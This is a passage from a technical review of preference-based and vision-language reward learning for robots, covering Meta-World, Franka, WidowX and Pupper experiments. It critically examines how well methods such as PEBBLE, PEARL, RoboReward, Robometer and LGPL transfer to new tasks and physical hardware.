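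Choosing pairs by disagreement often produced two clips that looked identical to a person because they differed only by slight changes in the joint positions. This problem did not come up in the scripted experiments because a script can pick the better clip by adding up the rewards, while a person has to guess. The researchers therefore let users skip a question, though a skip still counted against the budget. They also drew more pairs at random, including half of those for the window and door tasks, and trained the policy for longer between rounds.

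With these changes, the pretrained model did better than PEBBLE on the point and Reacher tasks. PEBBLE could not close the window. On the window and door tasks, the expert also skipped fewer questions with the pretrained model and agreed with the true reward more often, probably because the pretrained reward draws the policy towards objects early, which makes the clips easier to tell apart. Near the end of training on the window task, for example, one question from the pretrained model showed a closed window beside an open one, while PEBBLE's question showed two arm positions that were hard to distinguish.

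Three more users, all with experience in robot learning, repeated the Reacher task. Each of the four users gave 48 answers per policy, and the pretrained model beat PEBBLE for all four. The pretrained model had already trained on 48,000 simulated labels for 12 other target positions.

Performance declined when fewer than 75% of a user's answers matched the true reward. That figure comes from only four users, so it is a rough warning level rather than a measured threshold. Every disagreement also counts as a mistake under this measure, which is reasonable for reaching a marked point but not for a matter of taste such as the drone's powerloop.

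### The Franka Panda tests

Hejna and Sadigh's tests on the Franka Panda involved moving the gripper to a goal position or pushing a five-centimetre block to one. Only the learned reward provided information about the goal's location. All the labels were again simulated, and the policies were transferred from simulation to the real arm. Pretraining used 6,000 labels for each of 75 reaching goals and 20,000 for each of 16 pushing goals, with one goal held out for validation. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final distance from the goal on the real arm.

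| Task | Labels on the new task | Few-shot error | PEBBLE error | Success limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, goal 12.5 cm high | 200 | 0.061 ± 0.041 m | 0.105 ± 0.056 m | 0.025 m |
| Reach, goal 25 cm high | 200 | 0.056 ± 0.009 m | 0.129 ± 0.067 m | 0.025 m |
| Push, first goal | 2,000 | 0.188 ± 0.175 m | 0.280 ± 0.065 m | 0.05 m |
| Push, second goal | 2,000 | 0.056 ± 0.035 m | 0.173 ± 0.097 m | 0.05 m |

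The pretrained model reduced the average error by between a third and two thirds, but every average still exceeds the limit that Hejna and Sadigh set for success. The second pushing goal came closest, at 5.6 cm against a limit of 5 cm. They found that goal easier for both methods, probably because the cameras tracked the block better on that side of the table. At the first pushing goal, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so some attempts must have ended much closer to the goal than others.

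The researchers did four training runs for each reaching goal and only two for each pushing goal, and tested each run from four starting positions. The errors also combine the effects of a learned reward that may have been slightly wrong and a simulator that didn't match the real arm. The experiment supports only the conclusion that an advantage gained in simulation can carry over to a real robot. It provides no evidence about whether people can teach a physical arm, or whether 200 answers are enough for the arm to reach reliably.

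### When the pretrained model gets in the way

A pretrained reward model favours solutions that resemble those of the earlier tasks. In the human experiment, PEBBLE made real progress on closing the door, although it had failed with the window. Hejna and Sadigh think this was because the arm can close a door by slamming into it, whereas their pretrained model favours grasping the handle first. They cite this as an example of pretraining limiting the learned reward.

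Whether this counts as harm depends on what the person wants. Meta-World counts slamming a door as a success, but the owner of a real door might prefer a model that favours using the handle. The pretrained model would clearly be harmful if the new task required a movement that the earlier tasks had penalised or never included. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward trained from scratch to do better on a task far outside the pretraining set, but they did not test how different the task would have to be.

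One simple check is to set aside some of the new answers and compare how well the adapted model and a model trained from scratch on the remaining answers predict them. With 20 answers set aside, only a large difference is informative. Even so, a pretrained model that predicts no better than chance probably doesn't help.

In the opposite failure, a few new answers can destroy what the model had learned. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, call this *catastrophic reward forgetting*. They started with a reward model for closing a drawer and trained it further on 200 simulated comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. The new model gave high scores only to a narrow range of states on the right, and a policy trained on it might push the table instead of the drawer. The comparisons covered only the side of approach and did not reinforce the original goal of closing the drawer.

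Their remedy keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction. If a layer has the weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. With the settings in *FLoRA*, a layer of 65,536 weights gets a correction with 8,192 adjustable numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original before the first new answer. On the drawer task, the combined score for closing the drawer and doing so in the preferred style was on average 19% higher than with the other adaptation methods.

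Marta and colleagues also ran the method on two physical robots. A Franka arm learned to close a drawer slowly, and a four-legged Spot learned to follow a person while staying on one side. A script answered the comparisons, but the researchers report no difference when they answered them themselves. Both experiments changed how a robot did a task it could already do, so they don't show that the correction would work for a new task.

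### Transferring labels without new answers

Liu and colleagues eliminated the need for human answers on the new task. Their method, PEARL, copies preference labels from an earlier task by matching clips between the two tasks. It compares how the clips within each task relate to one another, because gripper positions can differ too much between tasks to be used for matching. For example, a gripper passes through different positions when closing a faucet than when opening a window.

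Suppose the earlier task has two expert clips that are 1 unit apart and two random clips that are 4 units apart. In the new task, clips $a$ and $b$ are 1.2 units apart, and $c$ and $d$ are 5 units apart. In both tasks, the two pairs are far from each other. Matching $a$ and $b$ to the expert clips, and $c$ and $d$ to the random ones, gives squared mismatches of $(1-1.2)^2$ and $(4-5)^2$, or 1.04 in total. The reverse matching gives 23.84. PEARL therefore matches $a$ and $b$ to the expert clips and prefers them to $c$ and $d$.

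In general, PEARL finds a table of matching weights $T_{ij}$ between earlier clips $x_i$ and new clips $y_j$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\right|^2 T_{ij}T_{i'j'}$$

where $d_s$ and $d_t$ are distances within the earlier task and the new task. This is called *Gromov-Wasserstein* matching. Each new pair then takes its label from a weighted vote of the matching earlier pairs. The method relies on good clips being arranged differently from bad ones. If the expert and random clips were equally far apart within their groups, the reversed matching would fit just as well and would turn the labels around.

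Across ten pairs of simulated tasks, 74.9% of the copied labels were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. To handle the incorrect labels, Liu and colleagues used a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty. Policies trained this way succeeded in 78.1% of attempts, while a standard method given correct labels succeeded in 83.8%. The labels were most accurate for opening a window (87%) and least accurate for lifting a cube (63%). Accuracy tended to fall as the tasks became less alike. The method also requires both tasks to use the same motor commands.

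PEARL is "zero-shot" only in that its reward model received no preference labels from the new task. The Meta-World policies learned from stored trajectories, which Liu and colleagues had produced by running PEBBLE on that task with 2,000 to 8,000 simulated labels, so the data already contained good behaviour. A team facing a truly new task would not have such trajectories, and Liu and colleagues did not test PEARL without them or on a physical robot.

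*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this dependence by letting the policy gather its own experience on the new task. People first compared 100 pairs of clips for each of the earlier tasks, of which there were usually two or three. A network learned from these answers to summarise each clip as a short list of numbers, and the difference between two clips' lists represented the comparison. The program matched these differences across tasks, so a pair in which one gripper approached its object more directly could match a similar pair involving another object, or even another robot. The reward model trained on the earlier answers was also the starting point for the new task.

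The program multiplies two measures of confidence to give each copied label a weight between 0 and 1, so that doubtful labels have little effect on the reward. The first measure is 0.8 if 80% of the matching weight comes from earlier pairs in which the first clip won. The second shrinks as the new pair looks less like anything in the earlier tasks, and is 0.37 for a pair that looks about as familiar as the average earlier pair. A label with these two values would have a weight of 0.29.

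In simulation, PrefO2O matched or beat policies trained with correct labels on the new task. Wang and colleagues also tested Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot preference learning with 100 labels per earlier task and another 100 human labels on the new one, and it performed poorly throughout. Wang and colleagues say the method was originally pretrained on roughly ten thousand labels, but Hejna and Sadigh's experiments used 150,000 for each of ten tasks. The test therefore shows that few-shot preference learning performs poorly when pretraining data is scarce, but not that PrefO2O would outperform it if both methods had plenty.

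The researchers then ran simulation-trained policies on a physical Kinova Jaco2 arm. PrefO2O stacked one cube on another in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL succeeded twice at stacking and once at the container task, also in 10 attempts each. Ten attempts per task leave the exact rates uncertain, but the difference between 13 and 3 successes in 20 attempts is too large to attribute to chance. Unlike the Franka tests, these used human preferences, though only on earlier tasks.

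Wang and colleagues measured whether the robot completed the task but did not ask people whether they liked how it moved. The learned summaries suggest that mostly general competence transferred. They tracked most closely how far the gripper advanced towards the object, then how direct its path was, and only weakly how smoothly it moved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still cannot learn a preference about something absent from all the earlier tasks.

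A comparison also doesn't record why the person made the choice, and a model that learned the wrong reason will transfer it to new tasks. If the preferred box in every earlier clip was both large and red, the model might learn to reward color instead of size. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short written reason to each choice, such as "avoids collisions", and trains the model to explain the choice through that reason. The same words have the same numerical representation in every task, so the model can reuse what it learned about collisions. In simulation, policies trained with this method performed up to twice as well on new tasks as baselines did.

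A robot can transfer a personal style to a new task when the style has a label. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on demonstrations labelled with styles such as "near" or "far" from an obstacle, without using comparisons. The model learned both to move in a requested style and to recognise the style of a demonstration. It then labelled unmarked demonstrations of a new task, and the policy trained on those labels.

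On a physical UR5e arm, the researchers transferred preferences about obstacle clearance from carrying objects to pushing a bowl, and preferences for direct or bank shots from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the requested style in 92.5% of attempts, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training on the unlabelled demonstrations. Each choice had two options, so 52.5% is about what a robot would score if it ignored the request. The method removes the need to label demonstrations of the new task, but it still needed 100 of them per task, and they had to include both styles.

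## Using reward models trained across many robots and tasks

The networks in few-shot preference learning take one robot's readings as input, so engineers can't reuse them on a robot with different joints or sensors. Newer reward models instead take camera video and an instruction such as "open the drawer". Most start from a *vision-language model* (VLM), a large neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. One such model can score many robots and tasks, and an engineer can apply it to a new task without collecting comparisons. But these models mostly measure how far the robot has got in its task, not how well a particular person likes its behaviour.

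### Asking an off-the-shelf model to compare images

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, had a VLM answer the comparisons instead of a person. The user writes one sentence describing the goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". The rest is automatic:

1. The policy controls a simulated robot, and the program stores camera images.
2. The program draws two of the images at random.
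3. The VLM describes both images and compares how well they achieve the goal.
4. The program gives this analysis back to the VLM, which returns 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better and −1 if it finds no difference. The program discards the pairs marked −1.
5. A reward network learns from the remaining labels through the Bradley-Terry model, treating each image as a segment of length one. The policy then learns from this reward as in PEBBLE.

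On six of seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and straightening a rope, the resulting policies matched or beat policies trained on simulated labels. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the benchmark's hand-written reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

The researchers also tried asking the VLM for a score between 0 and 1 for each image. This worked worse on every task. For the drawer, most scores were 0, and the reward network learned to predict 0 everywhere. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings use a VLM's feedback more efficiently than comparisons, so the better question format isn't settled. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy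 directly on the VLM's preferences.

RL-VLM-F was tested under favourable conditions, without a physical robot. For the three tasks with a robot arm, Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent so that the VLM would attend to the object. Real camera images would need editing to achieve this. The VLM's labels were less accurate when the two images being compared showed similar progress, and a single image can't show whether a movement was smooth.

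### Training a model on progress scores

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model specifically to score robots' attempts at tasks. The model takes an instruction and a video of a whole attempt, and outputs a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). A score of 4 means the attempt missed one minor requirement.

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. These are all successes, so they all score 5. A smaller set comes from RoboArena, where human evaluators scored how well robot policies carried out instructions. To get more failures, the researchers altered the successful examples in two ways:

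- They changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot, and partial progress if it was to put the pepper on a shelf. Language models wrote the new instructions.
- They cut the video short, so that the robot stopped partway through the original task.

A VLM then checked the altered examples and rejected those with doubtful scores. This left 45,072 scored examples for training, which the researchers used to fine-tune Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest mean absolute error on separate validation examples:

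$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|$$

Here $r_i$ is the correct score for attempt $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is the predicted score. For example, predicting 5 when the correct score is 3 is an error of 2.

On 2,831 test examples checked by people, the larger model's average error was 0.665. The same VLM without this training had an error of 0.892, and GPT-5 mini, the best off-the-shelf model tested, had 0.691. Removing the altered examples raised the smaller model's error from 0.845 to 1.450, and removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075.

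Other general reward models appeared at about the same time. *TOPReward* (2026) prompts a VLM with no robot-specific training to judge whether a video shows the task completed, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also uses VLMs to generate robot rewards.

### Training a model on comparisons of whole attempts

Progress labels are easy to produce for a successful demonstration, which starts at 0 and ends at 1, but much harder for a failed attempt, such as a robot carrying a marker to a pen holder and dropping it beside the holder. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem by using comparisons. A successful attempt can be ranked above a failed one without anyone deciding how much progress the failed one made.

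Their dataset contains just over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and simulated robots. A program builds pairs from it in three ways:

1. It takes two attempts at the same task with different outcomes and prefers the successful one. For RoboArena attempts, it prefers the one with the higher human progress score.
2. It takes videos of two different tasks, gives the model the instruction for one of them, and prefers the video that matches.
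3. It takes a successful demonstration and plays part of it backwards. The forward version is preferred to the one in which the robot undoes its work.

The program reduces each video to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality. The model, also based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, then produces three outputs: the probability $q$ that the first video is better, the progress at each frame of the first video, and the probability at each frame that the task is complete. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

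$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, but Robometer computes $q$ by processing the two videos together, so it can relate details in one to details in the other. The Bradley-Terry model would instead score each video separately.

For a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the correct progress at frame $t$ is taken to be

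$$p_t=\frac{t}{T}$$

The fourth of eight frames therefore has a progress of 0.5. A video of the wrong task has a progress of 0 throughout, and progress falls while a video runs backwards. This formula treats time as progress, so progress rises even while a demonstrator pauses. Many operators also left the recording running after they had finished the task. Liang and colleagues corrected for this by watching ten recordings from each data source and estimating where the task ended.

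When a robot later trains with Robometer, there is only one video to score, and the reward comes from the progress output. The comparisons affect the reward indirectly, by changing the network that estimates progress.

### Accuracy on new robots and scenes

Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward on new task descriptions, but the recordings came from the same data sources as the training examples. Liang and colleagues recorded new videos at three institutions, in scenes absent from the training data of every model they compared. The videos showed human hands and five types of robot, and Robometer had not been trained on three of these six. Their paper gives two different sizes for this test set, 976 and 571 trajectories.

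One test measured how well each reward model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The score, Kendall's $\tau_a$, is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. Robometer scored 0.64, which corresponds to 82% of pairs ranked correctly if there are no ties. The two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47, and TOPReward scored 0.13. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's smaller dataset, so its lead over RoboReward came partly from its method and partly from the additional data.

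Robometer's accuracy varied considerably between robots. It scored 0.87 on an SO-101 arm and 0.57 on a two-armed Trossen, both kinds of arm absent from its training data. Each score comes from about 30 trajectories, so neither is precise.

Training on progress alone gave a ranking score of only 0.31, although the predicted reward still rose steadily during successful videos. Its correlation with time was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the full model. A model could get a high correlation just by estimating how much time had passed, so the correlation is a poor guide to whether a reward distinguishes success from failure. Adding comparisons raised the ranking score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Replacing the joint comparison with a Bradley-Terry loss gave a score of 0.33.

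Liang and colleagues also tested the prompt from RL-VLM-F with GPT-5 mini, using the last frame of each video. When the attempts differed in quality, GPT-5 mini ordered 55.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for Robometer. The prompt allows an answer of no difference, which can't match the correct order, so some of the errors may be abstentions. RL-VLM-F would discard those pairs during training.

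### Training physical robots on the scores

Both teams then used their reward models to improve policies on real arms. They started with policies already trained on large sets of demonstrations and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called DSRL. DSRL leaves the original policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it, because different noise produces different movements. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts.

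| Physical task | Before training | Human success labels | RoboReward | Robometer | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | not tested | 10% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | not tested | 45% |
| Move a bowl from a rack to the table | 20% | not tested | 55% | 85% | not tested |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | not tested | 20% | 70% | not tested |

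Lee and colleagues ran the first two tasks on a WidowX arm. Rewards from a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure still worked best, but RoboReward came close on the drawer, with 16 successes against 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an off-the-shelf VLM made for robotics, did worse on both tasks, which fits its higher error on the test examples.

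Liang and colleagues ran the other two tasks on a Franka arm. Robometer detected when each attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. On the bowl task, the policy improved from 4 successes in 20 attempts to 17 after at most 45 minutes of training, even though people had provided no preference comparisons for that task.

Robometer also helped when the SO-101 arm learned only from stored attempts, many of them failures. Across two tasks, the arm succeeded on average 2.4 times as often with Robometer as with the best alternative reward.

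The results are good evidence that a general reward model can improve a physical robot's success rate. The tasks were short and the policies already succeeded occasionally, so the results don't show that the model's scores could train a robot starting from random movement. Nobody measured whether people preferred the improved behaviour.

### False successes, near misses and camera angles

A *false success* occurs when the reward model marks a failed attempt as complete. This is especially harmful in automatic training because it ends the attempt and rewards the policy for the failure. In the bowl experiment, RoboReward made 51 success calls, 45 of them false. It often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Robometer made 18 success calls, all correct.

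This test put RoboReward at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues designed the model to score finished attempts, but Liang and colleagues also ran it on unfinished ones, which gave it many more chances to declare success too early. They also used the smaller version of the model. Robometer's perfect record is based on only 18 calls, so a true false-success rate of up to about 15% is hard to rule out.

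In a separate test on 100 Franka attempts at seven tasks, Robometer missed 23% of the failures and wrongly flagged 30% of the successes, averaged over the tasks. RoboReward missed 31% and wrongly flagged 37%. GPT-5 mini never flagged a success but missed 80% of the failures. For folding a towel, where a bad fold can look much like a good one, Robometer missed 46% of the failures.

Near misses are hard for the same reason. In the corn task, the arm often dropped the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave this a score of 5. The policy then moved on to the lid without finishing the first stage. Robometer was 97.6% accurate on pairs showing different tasks but 82.5% on pairs showing better and worse attempts at the same task.

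RoboReward and Robometer both address this problem mainly by training on more failures that resemble successes. RoboReward uses changed instructions and shortened videos, while Robometer uses reversed videos and real failed attempts. Removing the reversed videos lowered Robometer's ranking score from 0.64 to 0.48, a larger effect than removing any other kind of pair. Further training on a robot's own failures can also help. On RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 successful and failed attempts, it raised the ranking score from 0.44 to 0.79.

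The effect of viewpoint is harder to quantify. RoboReward's average error was 0.665 overall but 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed xArm in Tokyo. Such datasets differ in robot and scene as well as camera, so the gap can't be attributed to the camera alone. Liang and colleagues excluded one dataset's wrist-camera videos because the object was often out of view, but wrist cameras worked best when the team searched another collection for useful clips. They trained their model on videos from many viewpoints, but an engineer should still test it on a few known successes and failures filmed with the camera the robot will use.

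Even with more viewpoints, a weak grip may be invisible until the object slips, and a brief collision can fall between the sampled frames. Liang and colleagues suggest training on more closely spaced frames and adding a separate output for safety. Vague instructions also cause errors. On a long coffee-making task, predicted progress stalled when the instruction was brief but rose steadily when it spelled out the steps.

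### Progress and preference

The word "preference" in these papers can be misleading. In Robometer, it usually means a program has marked one video as showing more progress than another. The table shows where the labels come from and includes the drone study for contrast.

| Training examples | What determines the label | Do they record personal taste? |
|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F's image pairs | A VLM's judgement of which image is closer to a written goal | No |
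| RoboReward's altered videos and instructions | Automatic scoring, checked by a VLM | No |
| RoboArena attempts, used by RoboReward and Robometer | A person's score for how well the robot carried out the instruction | No, although people gave the scores |
| Robometer's successes and failures | The recorded outcome | No |
| Robometer's videos of different tasks | Which video matches the instruction | No |
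| Robometer's forward and reversed videos | The direction of playback | No |
| The drone's powerloop clips | Which loop the annotator liked better | Yes |

A robot can succeed at opening a drawer with either a smooth pull or a yank. RoboReward's rubric gives both attempts a 5 if the instruction only asks for an open drawer. Robometer's program pairs attempts at the same task only if their outcomes or progress scores differ, so it would never compare these two. Its progress labels don't separate them either, because they start near 0 and end at 1 in both videos, however quickly the drawer moved. If the model favours one style, that is a side effect of the demonstrations it learned from and may not match what the user wants.

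A user can state some preferences in the instruction. Robometer's training data includes tasks such as stirring three times, and its test set includes moving a computer mouse to a new place while avoiding another object. This works only for preferences that people can put into words and a camera can capture.

For other preferences, the robot still needs comparisons from the person. A general reward model could reward completing the task, such as opening the drawer, so people would only need to compare successful attempts that differ in style. An engineer could also fine-tune the general model on those comparisons. Liang and colleagues did most of the RoboFAC adaptation by training a small correction of the kind used in FLoRA, which took about eight hours on one graphics processor. But the examples they used recorded success and failure, so the experiment doesn't show how many comparisons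 it would take to teach a personal style.

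## Letting a language model propose behaviours for people to rank

A general reward model can train a robot to finish a task, but people still have to show which way of doing it they like. These preferences matter a lot for four-legged robots, which can cross a room at the requested speed while looking either playful or nervous. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh reduce the number of runs a person has to judge by having a language model choose which runs to show. Their method, language-guided preference learning (LGPL), draws on what a language model has learned about words like "happy", whereas few-shot preference learning draws on comparisons from earlier tasks.

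### One controller for every way of walking

LGPL trains the robot's controller before any user arrives. The controller takes five numbers that specify how to walk. The first is forward speed, the second is pitch (how far the body tilts forwards or backwards), and the other three each represent a gait. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a pace, the two legs on the same side move together, and in a bound the front feet land together, then the back feet. The chosen gait is set to 1 and the others to 0, so (0.5, 0.1, 1, 0, 0) would mean a trot at half a metre per second with a slight tilt.

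Write $\omega$ for this vector. The reward for following it is

$$r_\omega(s,a) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \phi_j(s,a,\omega_j)$$

Each $\phi_j$ compares one part of the request with what the robot is doing, and $\alpha_j$ sets that part's weight. For pitch, $\phi_j$ is the squared difference between the requested tilt and the robot's current tilt, so it has to enter the sum as a penalty.

The policy trains in a simulator that keeps drawing new vectors at random. It receives the current vector along with readings such as the robot's joint angles, and reinforcement learning rewards it for walking as the vector specifies. A single network therefore learns every way of walking that the vector can describe. The same five numbers define the reward and command the policy, so once the program has found the vector for the walk a person wants, the robot can walk that way without retraining.

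### From a word to four candidates

How much a ranking reveals depends on which runs the person sees. Suppose someone wants the robot to walk at 0.45 metres per second, and the reward falls with the squared distance from that speed. If they see runs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, they rank 0.4 first, then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. Ranking 0.4 above 0.6 means the preferred speed is below 0.5, and ranking 0.6 above 0.2 means it is above 0.4. If the runs are at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 instead, they always rank the slower run higher, which shows only that the preferred speed is below 1.1.

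Random candidates often miss in this way, because four draws cannot cover every combination of speed, pitch and gait. Clark and colleagues use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to place the candidates closer to the answer:

1. An expert writes a prompt containing example vectors, each with a description of the walk it produces. This happens once, before anyone uses the system.
2. The user describes a behaviour, such as "happy".
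3. GPT-4 reads the examples and the description and writes several candidate vectors. The prompt asks for variety, and for "happy" GPT-4 produces trots and bounds at different speeds and pitches.
4. The policy runs once with each candidate, and the user ranks the runs from best to worst.
5. Gradient descent looks for the vector that makes this ranking most probable.
6. The program sets the largest of the three fitted gait numbers to 1 and the other two to 0, and the robot walks with the result.

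The final vector doesn't have to be one of GPT-4's candidates. In the speed example, the best-fitting value lies between two of the runs. But the candidates do have to differ, because if all four trot, the ranking can't show whether the person would have liked a bounding gait.

### Six pairs become 33,750

A ranking of four runs contains six pairwise comparisons, since the first run ranks above three others, the second above two and the third above one. LGPL fits the Bradley-Terry model to these pairs, with $r_\omega$ as the reward, by adjusting $\omega$ to reduce the usual cross-entropy loss.

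Six examples are very few to fit a vector to, so Clark and colleagues cut the runs into overlapping sub-segments and assume that the person's preference holds for every piece. They count $T-k$ pieces of length $k$ in a run of $T$ steps. Pairing every piece of the better run with every piece of the worse one gives $(T-k)^2$ comparisons for each of the six pairs. For runs of 100 steps and pieces of 25, the total is

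$$(100-25)^2 \times 6 = 33{,}750$$

The person has still made only one ranking. Four runs can be ordered in 24 ways, so the ranking carries at most $\log_2 24 = 4.6$ bits, however finely the program cuts the runs. Neighbouring pieces are also nearly identical, because they share 24 of their 25 steps.

The extra comparisons can even do harm. They assume that any second of the better run beats any second of the worse one, which is reasonable for a steady trot because each second looks much like the next. The assumption fails if the robot stumbles at the start of the better run and then walks well. And if a user accidentally swaps two neighbouring runs in the ranking, 5,625 comparisons get the wrong label. Cutting up the runs does give a fuller record of how the robot moved under each vector, because its actual speed and pitch vary from moment to moment.

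LGPL's figure of "as few as four queries" counts each ranked run as a query. Sorting four runs can take five two-way choices, so the unit differs slightly from the one in PEBBLE's label counts, but the number is still tiny. The 4.6 bits also have to cover everything GPT-4 leaves open. Picking one of three gaits takes 1.6 bits if all three are equally likely, which leaves 3 bits for speed and pitch, enough to distinguish eight combinations. Any finer precision has to come from the candidates.

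### Simulated rankings

Clark and colleagues first tested LGPL without users. An expert chose a target vector for each of five behaviours: happy, sad, scared, angry and excited. A script then ranked 4, 8 or 12 simulated runs by how much reward each earned under the target. The researchers repeated the test with five random seeds and measured the mean squared error between the fitted vector and the target.

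LGPL had an error of 0.223, compared with 0.455 for ranking randomly drawn candidates and 0.821 for taking a vector straight from GPT-4. The paper's introduction gives the reductions as 53% and 62%, but the errors above give 51% and 73%. For scale, a vector with the right speed and pitch but the wrong gait would have an error of 0.4, since two of its five numbers would be off by 1.

LGPL's advantage over random candidates was largest when the script ranked only a few runs. With four random runs, preference learning often did worse than GPT-4 alone. This fits the speed example, where ranking badly placed candidates gives little information. For "happy", GPT-4's first vector was already competitive. So ranking sometimes adds little to the language model's first guess, and it helps most when that guess is inaccurate.

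The test was easy in that the script ranked the runs without mistakes, using a reward of exactly the form that the learner was fitting. GPT-4 may also have had help that it would not have with an ordinary user. An expert wrote the examples in its prompt and an expert wrote the targets. If they were the same person, the examples already reflected the preferences that the method was supposed to discover.

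### Two small studies with people

In the first user study, 11 people watched videos of the five behaviours as produced by LGPL and three other methods. They preferred LGPL's version in 75.8% of comparisons. They were judging finished behaviours, and their answers weren't used to train the robot.

The second study is a better test of the method because the participants also supplied the descriptions and the rankings. Five people each described two behaviours, such as "nervous" or "playful". They ranked four of GPT-4's candidates for LGPL and four random candidates for ordinary preference learning, then compared the final behaviours from all the methods. The session took about 20 minutes. LGPL's version won 76.7% of its comparisons with the other three methods, which corresponds to 23 wins in 30.

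Participants in both studies also scored how well each behaviour matched the description, from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages and spreads that Clark and colleagues report.

| How the method chose the vector | 11 people watching videos | 5 people with their own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| LGPL | 5.46 ± 0.21 | 5.5 ± 0.41 |
| Ranking of random candidates | 4.44 ± 0.23 | 4.0 ± 0.49 |
| GPT-4 alone | 4.33 ± 0.21 | 3.9 ± 0.59 |
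| GPT-4 after verbal correction | not tested | 4.2 ± 0.56 |
| GPT-4 ranking its own candidates | 3.90 ± 0.30 | not tested |

LGPL leads by about a point in both columns, and the agreement between the two studies is somewhat reassuring. But the claim that ordinary users can shape a robot's walk with one ranking depends on five people and ten behaviours. A larger video study would be cheap. In *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies* (2025), 50 people recruited online judged which simulated gaits looked most natural. They took 15 minutes on average and earned $5 each, so payments came to about $250. The researchers dropped one person who had repeatedly called the same gait both the most and the least natural. Live sessions are harder to scale up because each participant needs the system running.

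### What ran on the physical robot

Clark and colleagues used Pupper v3, a small robot dog. According to its documentation's *Technical Specifications*, it weighs 3 kilograms, is 25 centimetres long when crouched, and has three joints in each leg. Its computer is a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist board. *Stanford Pupper* (2021) introduced an earlier model for research and teaching. Its parts cost less than $2,000, and it took under eight hours to build. Pupper v3 also has motorised ears, a speaker and a small screen for facial animations, but LGPL's vector controls none of these, so the robot has to express everything through its walk.

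Clark and colleagues report running their policies on the physical Pupper, which shows that such a controller can run on an inexpensive robot. They present the second user study as a test of real-world adaptation, but don't say whether the runs that people watched and ranked came from the robot or the simulator, so the preference scores can't count as measurements on hardware. They also give no figures for falls or for how closely the real robot followed its vectors.

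The distinction matters because a movement can lose its expression when a machine has to carry it out. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *EMoG* for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They recorded professional performers walking in six styles, including neutral, and fitted the movements to the robot's body. People who saw the fitted movements as animations named the intended style 77.3% of the time. A second group saw the same movements carried out in a physics simulator, where the robot's controller also had to keep it balanced, and named the style 65.3% of the time. The choice of controller also affected how much expression the movements kept. Lu and colleagues then ran their system on a real G1, which walked in visibly different postures, but they did not measure how well people recognised the real robot's styles.

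### Describing the behaviour in words alone

If GPT-4 can turn "happy" into a vector, the ranking might seem unnecessary. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built a system that relies on language alone. It uses a reward of the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

where each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$, $n_i$ turns that difference into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. To make the robot raise its body, for instance, $r_i$ is the current height minus the requested height.

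GPT-4 fills in the weights and targets in two stages. It first expands the instruction into a detailed description of the movement, following a template, and then writes code that sets the numbers. An optimiser plans the robot's movement under this reward and replans at every control step, so the user sees the result immediately. When the researchers removed the first stage and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often rewarded opening the drawer but left out any reward for bringing the hand to the handle.

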